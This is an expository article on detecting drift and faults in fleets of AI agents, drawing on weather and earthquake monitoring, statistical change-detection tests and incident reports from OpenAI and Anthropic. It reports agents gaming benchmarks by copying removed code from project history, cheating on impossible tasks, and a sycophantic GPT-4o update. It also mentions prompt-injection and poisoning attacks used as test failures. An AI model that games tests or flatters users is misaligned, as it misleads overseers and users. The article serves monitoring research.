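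In January 2022, the shock wave from the Hunga Tonga eruption triggered warnings for many satellites at once. *Use of machine learning for the detection and classification of observation anomalies* (Dahoui, 2023) describes a machine-learning version of the alarm system that attributed the warnings to something other than bad data, mainly because so many independent sources showed the same event.

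No comparable law connects the agents in an AI fleet. What a hundred agents told their customers doesn't determine what the next agent should tell a different customer. The substitutes for such a law hold something constant, like the question, the customer group or the type of work.

### Asking the same questions again

A fixed probe sends the same question every time. If the answers change permanently, the cause must be the model or the system that serves it, since the test uses no customer input.

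Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a probe called Stability Monitor. Each check sends 800 short requests, with several for every prompt, and converts the answers into embeddings. For each prompt it calculates the energy distance between the old answers $X$ and the new answers $Y$:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

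The first term measures how far the new answers are from the old ones. The other two subtract the ordinary variation within each set. The software adds the distances for all prompts, then repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers together to estimate how large the total would be by chance alone. It raises an alert once the evidence from successive checks is strong enough.

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor by secretly changing a model they hosted themselves. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision, each at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In commercial use, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

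Another provider's copy of the model Kimi K2 set off an alert at nearly every check, while the copy run by the model's developer set off none. The constant alerts may come from the provider spreading requests over different machines rather than from constant updates. Spreading requests this way can produce answers that keep varying, which leaves the operator without a stable baseline.

### Cheaper tests of whether the model is the same

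In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed model equality testing, a way to check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. It compares the wording of many sampled answers, so checking often requires generating a lot of text. Newer methods need far less.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The method ignores the token and records the probabilities the model gave to its top candidates. These vary slightly even between identical requests, so it averages them over repeated requests and measures how far the averages have moved.

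The comparison of methods used 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. The alterations included deleting some of a model's weights and training it briefly on new conversations. The score below is the chance that a test gives a higher reading to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
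| Repeated algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first and last methods overlap, so the clear advantage over algebra questions is the lower price. Token probabilities did detect changes as small as a single training step.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. They counted a change only when a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, partly because they had no way to check whether a suspected change was real. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The false alarm rate is therefore unknown. The method also works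 only on endpoints that return token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did so.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method that needs only the text of the reply. It searches for "border inputs", which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model makes one token more likely, and the model then gives that token every time.

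The test uses five prompts, each sent three times, to which an unchanged model is equally likely to respond with either of two tokens. On a single prompt, that model would give the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four, which is too often to justify an alert. If the five prompts behave independently, the chance of this happening on all five is about one in a thousand.

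This method scored 0.90 on a similar set of altered models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 at $67. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry in which the provider reported redirecting requests for one model to an entirely different one. But 22% of endpoints in a wider search yielded no border inputs.

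*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model that the operator runs, and reports better detection than earlier methods. The private copy is the closest equivalent here to a reference instrument, because the provider can't change it. But the operator can get one only if the model is open. A dishonest provider could also try to evade the test, for example by substituting another model for only some requests, a case that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers.

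The cheapest probes are also the hardest to interpret. A forecaster can interpret a departure of 2.5 °C from its size and direction, but a shift in the reply to "x" shows only that something changed, not whether the agents have become worse at handling refunds. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using such a test to trigger a more thorough one.

### Comparing the new version with the old

A more thorough test gives both versions of an agent the same saved cases. *RADE* (2026) measures the difference as

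$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

where $g(x)$ is the type of outcome for case $x$, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. Suppose that the new version refuses 20 refunds out of 1,000 that the old one approved, and approves 20 that the old one refused. The approval rate is unchanged, but $D$ is 4% and an engineer can read the 40 cases. The operator should also run the old version twice, because if it disagrees with itself on 3% of cases, most of the 4% may be ordinary variation.

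The formula can't detect a worse answer of the same type. For example, it counts both a polite refusal and a rude one as refusals. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness as well.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of several Claude models that found differences of this kind. One model wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data that the receiving program might not expect. A database function from one model passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests a silent change at the provider, but a single failure could equally be due to chance.

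Saved cases become outdated as customers change. An A/B test avoids this by giving the new version to a small random share of current users. Both versions then serve the same kinds of customers in the same week, so the old version's results show what would have happened without the update. This is closer to a forecast than a fixed probe is, but it gives the expected outcome only for a group, not for a single conversation.

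A/B tests also need a lot of data to detect small changes. An operator needs roughly 15,000 rated cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in positive ratings from 90% to 89%. The tests can detect changes only in what the operator has chosen to measure.

### Learning what normal logs look like

A learned baseline uses the agents' ordinary work, while the methods so far test the model or compare versions of it. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each of several multi-agent applications and trained autoencoders on the logs. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error signals an anomaly.

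One autoencoder receives measures such as running time, token counts and tool use. A second receives embeddings of what the agents wrote, and a third combines the two. Each test used 200 runs, half of them with a deliberate failure. The table compares the combined detector with GPT-4o, which Solomon and colleagues asked to judge the same logs.

| Failure | LumiMAS: caught | LumiMAS: false alarms | GPT-4o: caught | GPT-4o: false alarms |
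|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions from the user | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information in the agents' database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

The false alarm columns give the share of normal runs that the detector flagged. LumiMAS did best on malicious web pages, but that attack sent the agents through a series of deceptive links, which made their runs look very different from normal ones. An attack that changed only one account number would probably be harder to detect. On the poisoned database, the combined detector flagged more normal runs than bad ones. The detector that used only the agents' text did better there, catching 71% of bad runs with 28% false alarms.

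A baseline learned from the agents treats any fault present from the start as normal. Bias may be one such fault. Solomon and colleagues suggest that biased and unbiased runs look alike because the bias comes from the model's training. A weather forecast has less of this problem because most of its evidence comes from other instruments.

Even the best result in the table would be hard to use on its own. If 10 of 10,000 runs encountered a malicious page, LumiMAS would catch about nine and raise about 600 false alarms. A second step, in which a language model classifies the flagged logs, cut false alarms by about 60% on average. The detector alone takes less than a tenth of a second per run on average, compared with more than eight seconds for the fastest language-model judge.

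Dahoui's machine-learning alarm system at ECMWF uses the same type of autoencoder as LumiMAS, which monitors AI agents. Its input statistics include the differences between observations and the forecast, which exclude most ordinary weather variation. LumiMAS has no forecast to subtract, so its error can rise because the agents are failing or because their work is unfamiliar. In tests of LumiMAS, replacing a tool required retraining, but rewording a task usually did not.

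### Whether the model, the users or the task changed

Suppose a company's agents granted refunds in 12% of cases last month and 19% this month. A new model might be granting refunds more readily, but a change in the mix of cases could also explain the whole rise. If 20% of last month's cases involved faulty goods, and the agents refunded 40% of those and 5% of the rest, they gave refunds in 8% + 4% = 12% of all cases. If faulty goods now make up 40% of cases, the same refund rates give 16% + 3% = 19%.

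The usual statistical tests would detect this change but not its cause. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes two that have become standard in industry: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measures, such as running time, and the population stability index for categories, such as types of case. Both compare an old distribution with a new one. If an operator applies them only to refunds, a change in the customers and a change in the model can produce the same result.

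Replaying last month's cases distinguishes a change in the model from a change in the customers' cases. If the current agents again refund about 12% of the old cases, the model probably hasn't changed in any way that matters here, and the operator should look at the new cases. If they refund 19% of the old cases, the customers can't be the cause. Fixed probes give similar evidence using fewer resources, but they may miss a change that affects only refund decisions.

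A change in the task changes the right answer for the same input. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses the established terms data drift for a change in the inputs and concept drift for a change in the relationship between an input and the desired output. If the company extends its return period from 30 to 60 days and puts the new rule in the prompt, refunds rise even on replayed cases, as they would if the model had started approving refunds more readily. To tell the two causes apart, the operator needs a dated record of every change to prompts, policies and models.

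If nobody updates the prompt, the agents will keep refusing returns made after 30 days. Their refund rate will match its baseline and the probes will detect nothing, even though many of the refusals will now be wrong.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had several of these baselines in place when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but it still released a version that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened.

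Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on its standard test questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the model.

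The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring after the launch found the problem within days, but by then the update had reached ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put their number at 500 million a week.

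The A/B test was weak evidence because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the signals that trained the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, training pushes the model towards flattery and the test then scores the flattery as an improvement. The model and its baseline shared an error, a problem weather services would recognise, so the departure looked favourable. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

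OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. These should help catch sycophancy, but not the next behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. Before the April 2025 launch, the only warning had come from expert testers who felt uneasy.

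## Detecting a change that affects only a few of many nodes

The ChatGPT update of April 2025 reached every user, and OpenAI could see the problem in its overall signals within days. But a fault that affects only a small part of a fleet, such as the agents on one group of servers, hardly moves the fleet's average, and each affected agent may still score within its usual range. Statisticians first developed tests for small changes in a single stream of readings and later extended them to many streams.

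### The cumulative-sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test that adds up small departures over time. It keeps a running total, $S_t$, which starts at zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the reading on day $t$, minus its baseline and divided by its normal spread. Before any change, $x_t$ averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Each day the monitor adds the new value to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, $k$. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a long run of low readings can't offset a later rise. It raises an alert when the total, $S_t$, exceeds a threshold, $h$.

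Suppose $k$ is 0.5, $h$ is 5, and an agent's values over a week are 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.9, 2.1, 1.6 and 1.8. The total stays at zero for two days, then rises to 0.9, 1.3, 2.9, 4.0 and 5.3. The alert comes on the seventh day, even though none of the values would be remarkable on its own.

The allowance, $k$, determines which shifts can make the total build up. With $k$ at 0.5, normal readings lower the total by an average of 0.5 a day, while a lasting shift of one standard deviation raises it by an average of 0.5 a day. Operators usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect. Much smaller shifts then take a long time to detect. With $k$ at 0.5 and $h$ at 5, detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 142 days on average.

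The threshold sets the trade between false alarms and detection delay. These are the averages for $k = 0.5$:

| $h$ | Days between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 days | 2.7 days |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 days | 3.3 days |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 days | 4.0 days |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 days | 4.7 days |

Raising $h$ by one nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds only about two days to the delay for the smaller shift. A monitor that tested each reading separately would need a threshold of about 3.07 to match the false alarm rate in the third row. It would then take 52 days on average to detect a shift of 1 and 7 days for a shift of 2, but it would detect a shift of 4 faster than the cumulative sum, in 1.2 days rather than 2.0.

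The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that the test is exactly optimal by one standard measure, because no other test with the same false alarm rate has a shorter average delay in the worst case. The proof assumes that the operator knows how readings vary both before and after the change, but operators of AI fleets rarely know either.

Some researchers already use the test on agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes cumulative-sum alarms that learn only from successful runs, so they need no labelled failures. But settings that work for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a cumulative-sum monitor on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to long conversations with two other models. It caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma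 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure caught 11 and 16, but it raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that weren't drifting.

The figures in the table also assume that each day's reading is independent of the last. Conversations break this assumption, because each message responds to earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing instead for a change in how each entry depends on the earlier ones.

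### Combining thousands of streams

An operator could run a separate cumulative-sum test on each of 10,000 agents. With $h$ at 5, each test would give a false alarm about once in 931 days, so the fleet would produce about 11 a day. Raising $h$ to about 14 would reduce this to one false alarm in 931 days across the whole fleet, but the average delay in detecting a shift of 2 in any one agent would grow from 4 days to 10.

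This amounts to watching **the largest total** in the fleet. It works well when one node changes a lot, but it ignores 80 other nodes that may have moderately high totals on the same day.

**Adding all the totals** uses that evidence. In *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, Mei (2010) proposed raising an alert when the sum of the streams' $S_t$ values crosses a threshold. He proved that this rule achieves the shortest possible delay for every combination of affected streams, but only in the limit as false alarms become extremely rare. At practical thresholds, random variation in the unaffected streams can hide a change in a few affected ones. *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data* notes that the rule is easy to compute and does not require all the streams to change at once, but has a relatively long delay when few of them change.

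**Weighting for a small affected share** is a compromise. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, have the operator guess the share of streams a change would affect, $p_0$. For each possible starting day $j$, the monitor calculates

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\left(1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{(U_n^+)^2/2}\right)$$

where $U_n$ is the sum of stream $n$'s readings since day $j$, divided by the square root of the number of days. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The monitor uses whichever starting day gives the largest result and compares that with a threshold.

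The logarithm shrinks the contribution of streams that look normal. For example, when $p_0 = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.063 points to a stream with an ordinary value of $U_n = 1$ and 5.7 points to a stream with an unusual value of $U_n = 4$, a ratio of about 1 to 90. Simply adding the squared terms would give them 0.5 and 8 points, a ratio of 1 to 16.

Xie and Siegmund simulated 100 independent streams and set each rule to give one false alarm in about 5,000 time steps. When the affected streams shifted by one standard deviation, the average delays were:

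| Streams affected | Largest total | Sum of totals (Mei) | Weighted, $p_0 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

For the "largest total" column, Xie and Siegmund used a version of the statistic that estimates the size of the shift from the data. This version detected the change fastest only when a single stream changed. The weighted rule was second fastest in that case and fastest in every other row, even though it was set for 10% of streams changing, which was often far from the true share.

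The operator can use more than one guess of the affected share. In a test with 400 streams, Xie and Siegmund ran two versions of the weighted rule in parallel, with guesses of 2% and 33%, and raised an alert when either crossed its threshold. With one affected stream and a shift of 1.5, the delay fell from 23.3 steps to 17.8. They also found that guessing somewhat too high seems to hurt detection less than guessing too low.

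These rules treat the streams as interchangeable. Xie and Siegmund also consider sensors in known positions, where the monitor can look for a signal that fades with distance from its source. AI agents have no useful positions, but they do share components.

### Eighty agents out of 10,000

Suppose a company scores 10,000 agents every day, and a high score indicates trouble. The scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A fault then raises the scores of 80 agents by 2 standard deviations each. How soon would the company notice?

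The fleet's mean rises by 80 × 2 / 10,000, or 0.016. Its standard error is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the mean has moved by only 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone produces a rise at least that large about one day in 18.

Counting extreme scores works better. A normal score exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so the company expects 13.5 such scores a day. An affected agent's score exceeds 3 with probability 0.159, so the affected agents together add about 12.6 to the count. The count normally has a standard deviation of about √13.5, or 3.7, so this is a rise of 3.4 standard deviations. But someone would have to review all the flagged agents, and about half of them would have nothing wrong with them.

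If the 80 agents make up one server pool, the pool's mean rises by 2 while its standard error is 1/√80, or 0.11. That is a rise of about 18 standard errors. The pool doesn't have to match the fault exactly. For a pool of $m$ agents that includes all 80, the rise in standard errors is

$$\frac{80 \times 2}{m} \div \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} = \frac{160}{\sqrt{m}}$$

so a pool of 800 would still show a rise of 5.7.

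The company won't know in advance which pool to check, and the more groups it checks, the more false alarms it gets. Suppose it groups its agents by server, model version, prompt, tool and region, and ends up with 5,000 segments. To keep false alarms to about one in 1,000 days, it must raise the threshold for each segment to about 5.1 standard errors. With each of the other checks at a similar false alarm rate, the chances of an alert on the first day are:

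| What the monitor checks | Chance of an alert on day one |
|---|---|
| The largest single score | 5% |
| Mean of all 10,000 agents | 7% |
| Number of scores above 3 | about 45% |
| Mean of an 800-agent segment that includes the 80 | 72% |
| Mean of the 80-agent segment | almost 100% |

The weaker checks are more likely to detect the fault if it lasts. A cumulative-sum test on the fleet mean, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, would raise an alert after five or six days on average. That alert still wouldn't show which agents to investigate, whereas an alert from a segment would, and would also point to a likely cause.

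The company can calculate a pool's mean only if its logs record which server handled each case. The example also assumes that the agents' scores are independent. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, the fleet mean and the count vary much more from day to day than these figures indicate.

A person watching a dashboard can also miss a few bad agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes dashboards that display reading a file and running a system command with equal prominence, so an attacker's dangerous command can look like routine work. This constructed example shows how such a failure could happen but is not evidence that one has, because the paper's threats were drawn up with generative AI and then reviewed by an expert.

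### The 2025 routing fault at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a fault of almost exactly this size. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, on 5 August 2025, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer inputs. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, the same share as 80 agents in 10,000.

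Two more faults followed in late August. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally made models produce the wrong characters, such as Thai words in an English answer. At about the same time, a rewrite of the code that picks each next token exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely token. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

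On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that caused the wrong characters. On 4 September, 30 days after the routing fault began, it released a routing fix and removed the faulty token code from one model. It removed that code from another model on 12 September.

The fault could be much worse for individual users than 0.8% suggests. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request reached a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Others saw no problem, which made the reports contradictory.

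Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were describing. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy tests, and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks the final result can miss them. Small trial releases and engineers' spot checks hadn't caught the faults either. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when the user hadn't submitted them as feedback.

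**User reports** led Anthropic to investigate in late August, when they had become frequent and persistent enough. In early August they had been hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change because it had no clear way to match reports to recent changes. Users' specific examples later helped engineers separate the three faults.

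In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live system. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release and promised better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

Running evaluations on the live system might not have been enough in early August. If Anthropic had sent 500 test questions through the normal routing, only about four would have reached the wrong servers, too few to noticeably affect the overall score. At the peak, about 80 would have. Labelling each result with the server that produced it would have helped much more, because the affected requests shared a server pool. A simpler monitor could have counted the ordinary requests arriving at the long-input servers, without judging any answers. The postmortem doesn't report how much quality fell on those servers, so we can't calculate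 how much sooner a comparison by pool would have found the fault.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

A second decline, in March and April 2026, had nothing to do with the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Ended | Affected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
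| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Prompt instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Coding with three models |

Together the problems looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, because each one affected different work on a different schedule. Anthropic began investigating in early March but again had trouble distinguishing the reports from ordinary variation. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

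The evaluations failed differently for each change. With the lower reasoning effort, they showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. No statistical test could have settled the disagreement, because it was about how much quality users would give up for speed.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a change in how the software displayed the model's reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. An unrelated internal experiment made it even harder to reproduce. It took Anthropic more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

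Several weeks of testing found no harm from the instruction to write less. During the investigation, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model passes about 70% of 500 test tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a three-point drop.

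Users supplied most of the useful evidence. Soon after the reasoning change, they complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, which led Anthropic to reverse the change. Others reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, which fit a model that kept losing its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples online ultimately allowed it to identify and fix the problems.

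Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More staff will use the public version. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When later tested with that access, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

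Comparing server pools would have missed all three changes. The right group to examine for the deletion bug was sessions resumed after an hour, which few operators would think to define in advance. However, the bug also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Failed reuse is easy to count, so comparing its rate in resumed sessions and other sessions might have revealed the bug without anyone judging the quality of the code.

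Mei's rule also suits the staggered dates better than the weighted rule does. The weighted rule assumes a single starting day, while Mei's rule adds separate totals, so one group can change on 4 March and another on 26 March. Xie and Siegmund themselves suggest that Mei's rule could be useful in such cases.

### Patterns that no single record shows

A segment's average can reveal a fault only if the operator already measures something the fault changes. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looks for new kinds of misbehaviour by comparing what different groups of agents do.

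Their software splits each agent's log into separate actions, and a language model describes each one in two short lines: what the agent did and why. This removes details such as file names, so that similar actions in different projects look alike. The software turns the descriptions into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map. At each point $p$ on the map, it compares group $g$ with the average of the others:

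$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions near that point. High values mark actions that are unusually common in one group. A person then reads a few of them and decides whether they are a problem.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The project's history still contained the original code, and agents running on MiniMax-M2.5 were copying it from there. After the test's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

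Looking at a project's history is normal for a programmer, so a single record of it proves little. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action from another coding test, it called the step routine. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. The pattern was visible in the group because one model's agents looked at the history far more often than the others did.

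They also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed case of misbehaviour:

| Test | Hodoscope | Same method without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope therefore cut the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where confirmed misbehaviour made up 1.1% of actions. Its tasks are impossible to solve honestly, and the comparison group was the same model working on the original, solvable tasks.

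The counts apply within the group where the misbehaviour occurred. An operator with 125 server pools wouldn't know which to examine, and reading four actions from each would mean reading 500. Hodoscope also loses its advantage when all groups misbehave equally often, and it may miss something that happens in only one run. The evidence comes from benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a live fleet with a changing mix of customers.

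Reviewers can pass what they find to an automated monitor, with mixed results. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several models judging ImpossibleBench logs. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the share of cheating caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the examples may have narrowed the stronger model's attention to those tricks.

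Hodoscope examines a batch of logs after they have been collected. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that checks texts as they arrive and can change what it looks for as it runs. Normally, choosing a measure after seeing the data makes it impossible to control false alarms, because some measure will always look unusual by chance. This test avoids the problem by betting on each new text before seeing it.

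Before text $t$ arrives, the monitor uses the earlier texts to choose a function $f_t$ that it expects to be higher after a change, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. It then compares the new text, $X_t$, with $m$ older texts, $Z_1$ to $Z_m$, from before monitoring began:

$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i), \qquad M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t)$$

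The total $M_t$ is like the monitor's winnings from a series of bets, and $\lambda$ sets the size of each bet. If nothing has changed, the bets have no advantage on average, however the monitor chooses them. An alert at $M_t = 1{,}000$ should then give a false alarm in at most about one in 1,000 texts. This guarantee holds exactly only as the set of older texts becomes very large, but 30 were enough in tests.

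Zhou and colleagues tested the method at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI "scribe" drafts clinical notes and doctors correct them. They used rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that could change what they measured detected the update much faster than those with a fixed measure. One version, which used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, also showed that doctors were restructuring the drafts and deleting unnecessary text less often. The update had apparently improved the notes, and many of the rheumatologists agreed. Because the method can flag improvements as well as problems, someone still has to check which kind of change caused an alert.

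These methods treat records as separate, but agents can change one another's behaviour. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that asked each other questions and stored the answers. From step 400, one agent began replacing its answers with a useless stock phrase, up to 75% of the time. When it made this switch within ten steps, a single number summarising all five agents quickly went outside its normal limits. The other four agents also began to get more answers wrong, and only partly recovered. Unlike a fault in a thermometer, a fault in an agent can spread to its neighbours, so the number of affected nodes in an AI fleet may grow while the monitor is still collecting evidence.

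## Agreement between nodes, and faults that nodes share

The order in which a spreading disturbance reaches the nodes can show where it began, and earthquake warning depends on this. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, has a few seconds to decide whether shaking at several seismometers comes from one earthquake or from unrelated disturbances, such as passing lorries.

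### How separate triggers become one earthquake

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, followed by slower and more damaging S-waves. A warning system is designed to send its alert between the two. At each station, software compares the latest shaking with the average over a longer period and counts a sudden rise as a trigger.

Williamson, Lux and Allen (2023), in *Improving Out of Network Earthquake Locations Using Prior Seismicity*, describe how EPIC, usually the fastest of ShakeAlert's algorithms, combines the triggers. After one trigger, EPIC provisionally places the earthquake at that station. After a second, it moves the location to a point between the two. Once four stations have triggered, it tests a grid of possible starting points. For each point it calculates when the P-wave should have reached every station, and it chooses the point whose predicted times are closest to the real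 ones. In the version that Williamson and colleagues propose, the fit of a point $m$ is

$$L(m) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(t_i - \hat t_i(m))^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the trigger time at station $i$, $\hat t_i(m)$ is the predicted time, and $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty. A perfect fit scores 1. If the uncertainty is one second and four stations are each half a second off, the score is 0.61. If one of the four is instead four seconds off, it falls to about 0.0002.

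Four stations are a weak test, however. EPIC assumes that every earthquake starts 8 km down, so it only has to solve for latitude, longitude and starting time. Three trigger times usually fit some location even when there was no earthquake, so only the fourth can reveal that an earthquake is false.

EPIC also uses data from stations that have not triggered. It draws a circle around each possible starting point, just large enough to include the furthest triggered station, and rejects the point if too few of the stations inside have triggered. ShakeAlert gives the current minimum as 40%, so four triggers among 12 stations would fail. This check helps little with earthquakes at sea, where there are no stations. In one area off northern California, EPIC's average location error was 58 km, compared with 4 km elsewhere. Williamson and colleagues reduced the offshore error to 14 km by favouring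 places where earthquakes had started before.

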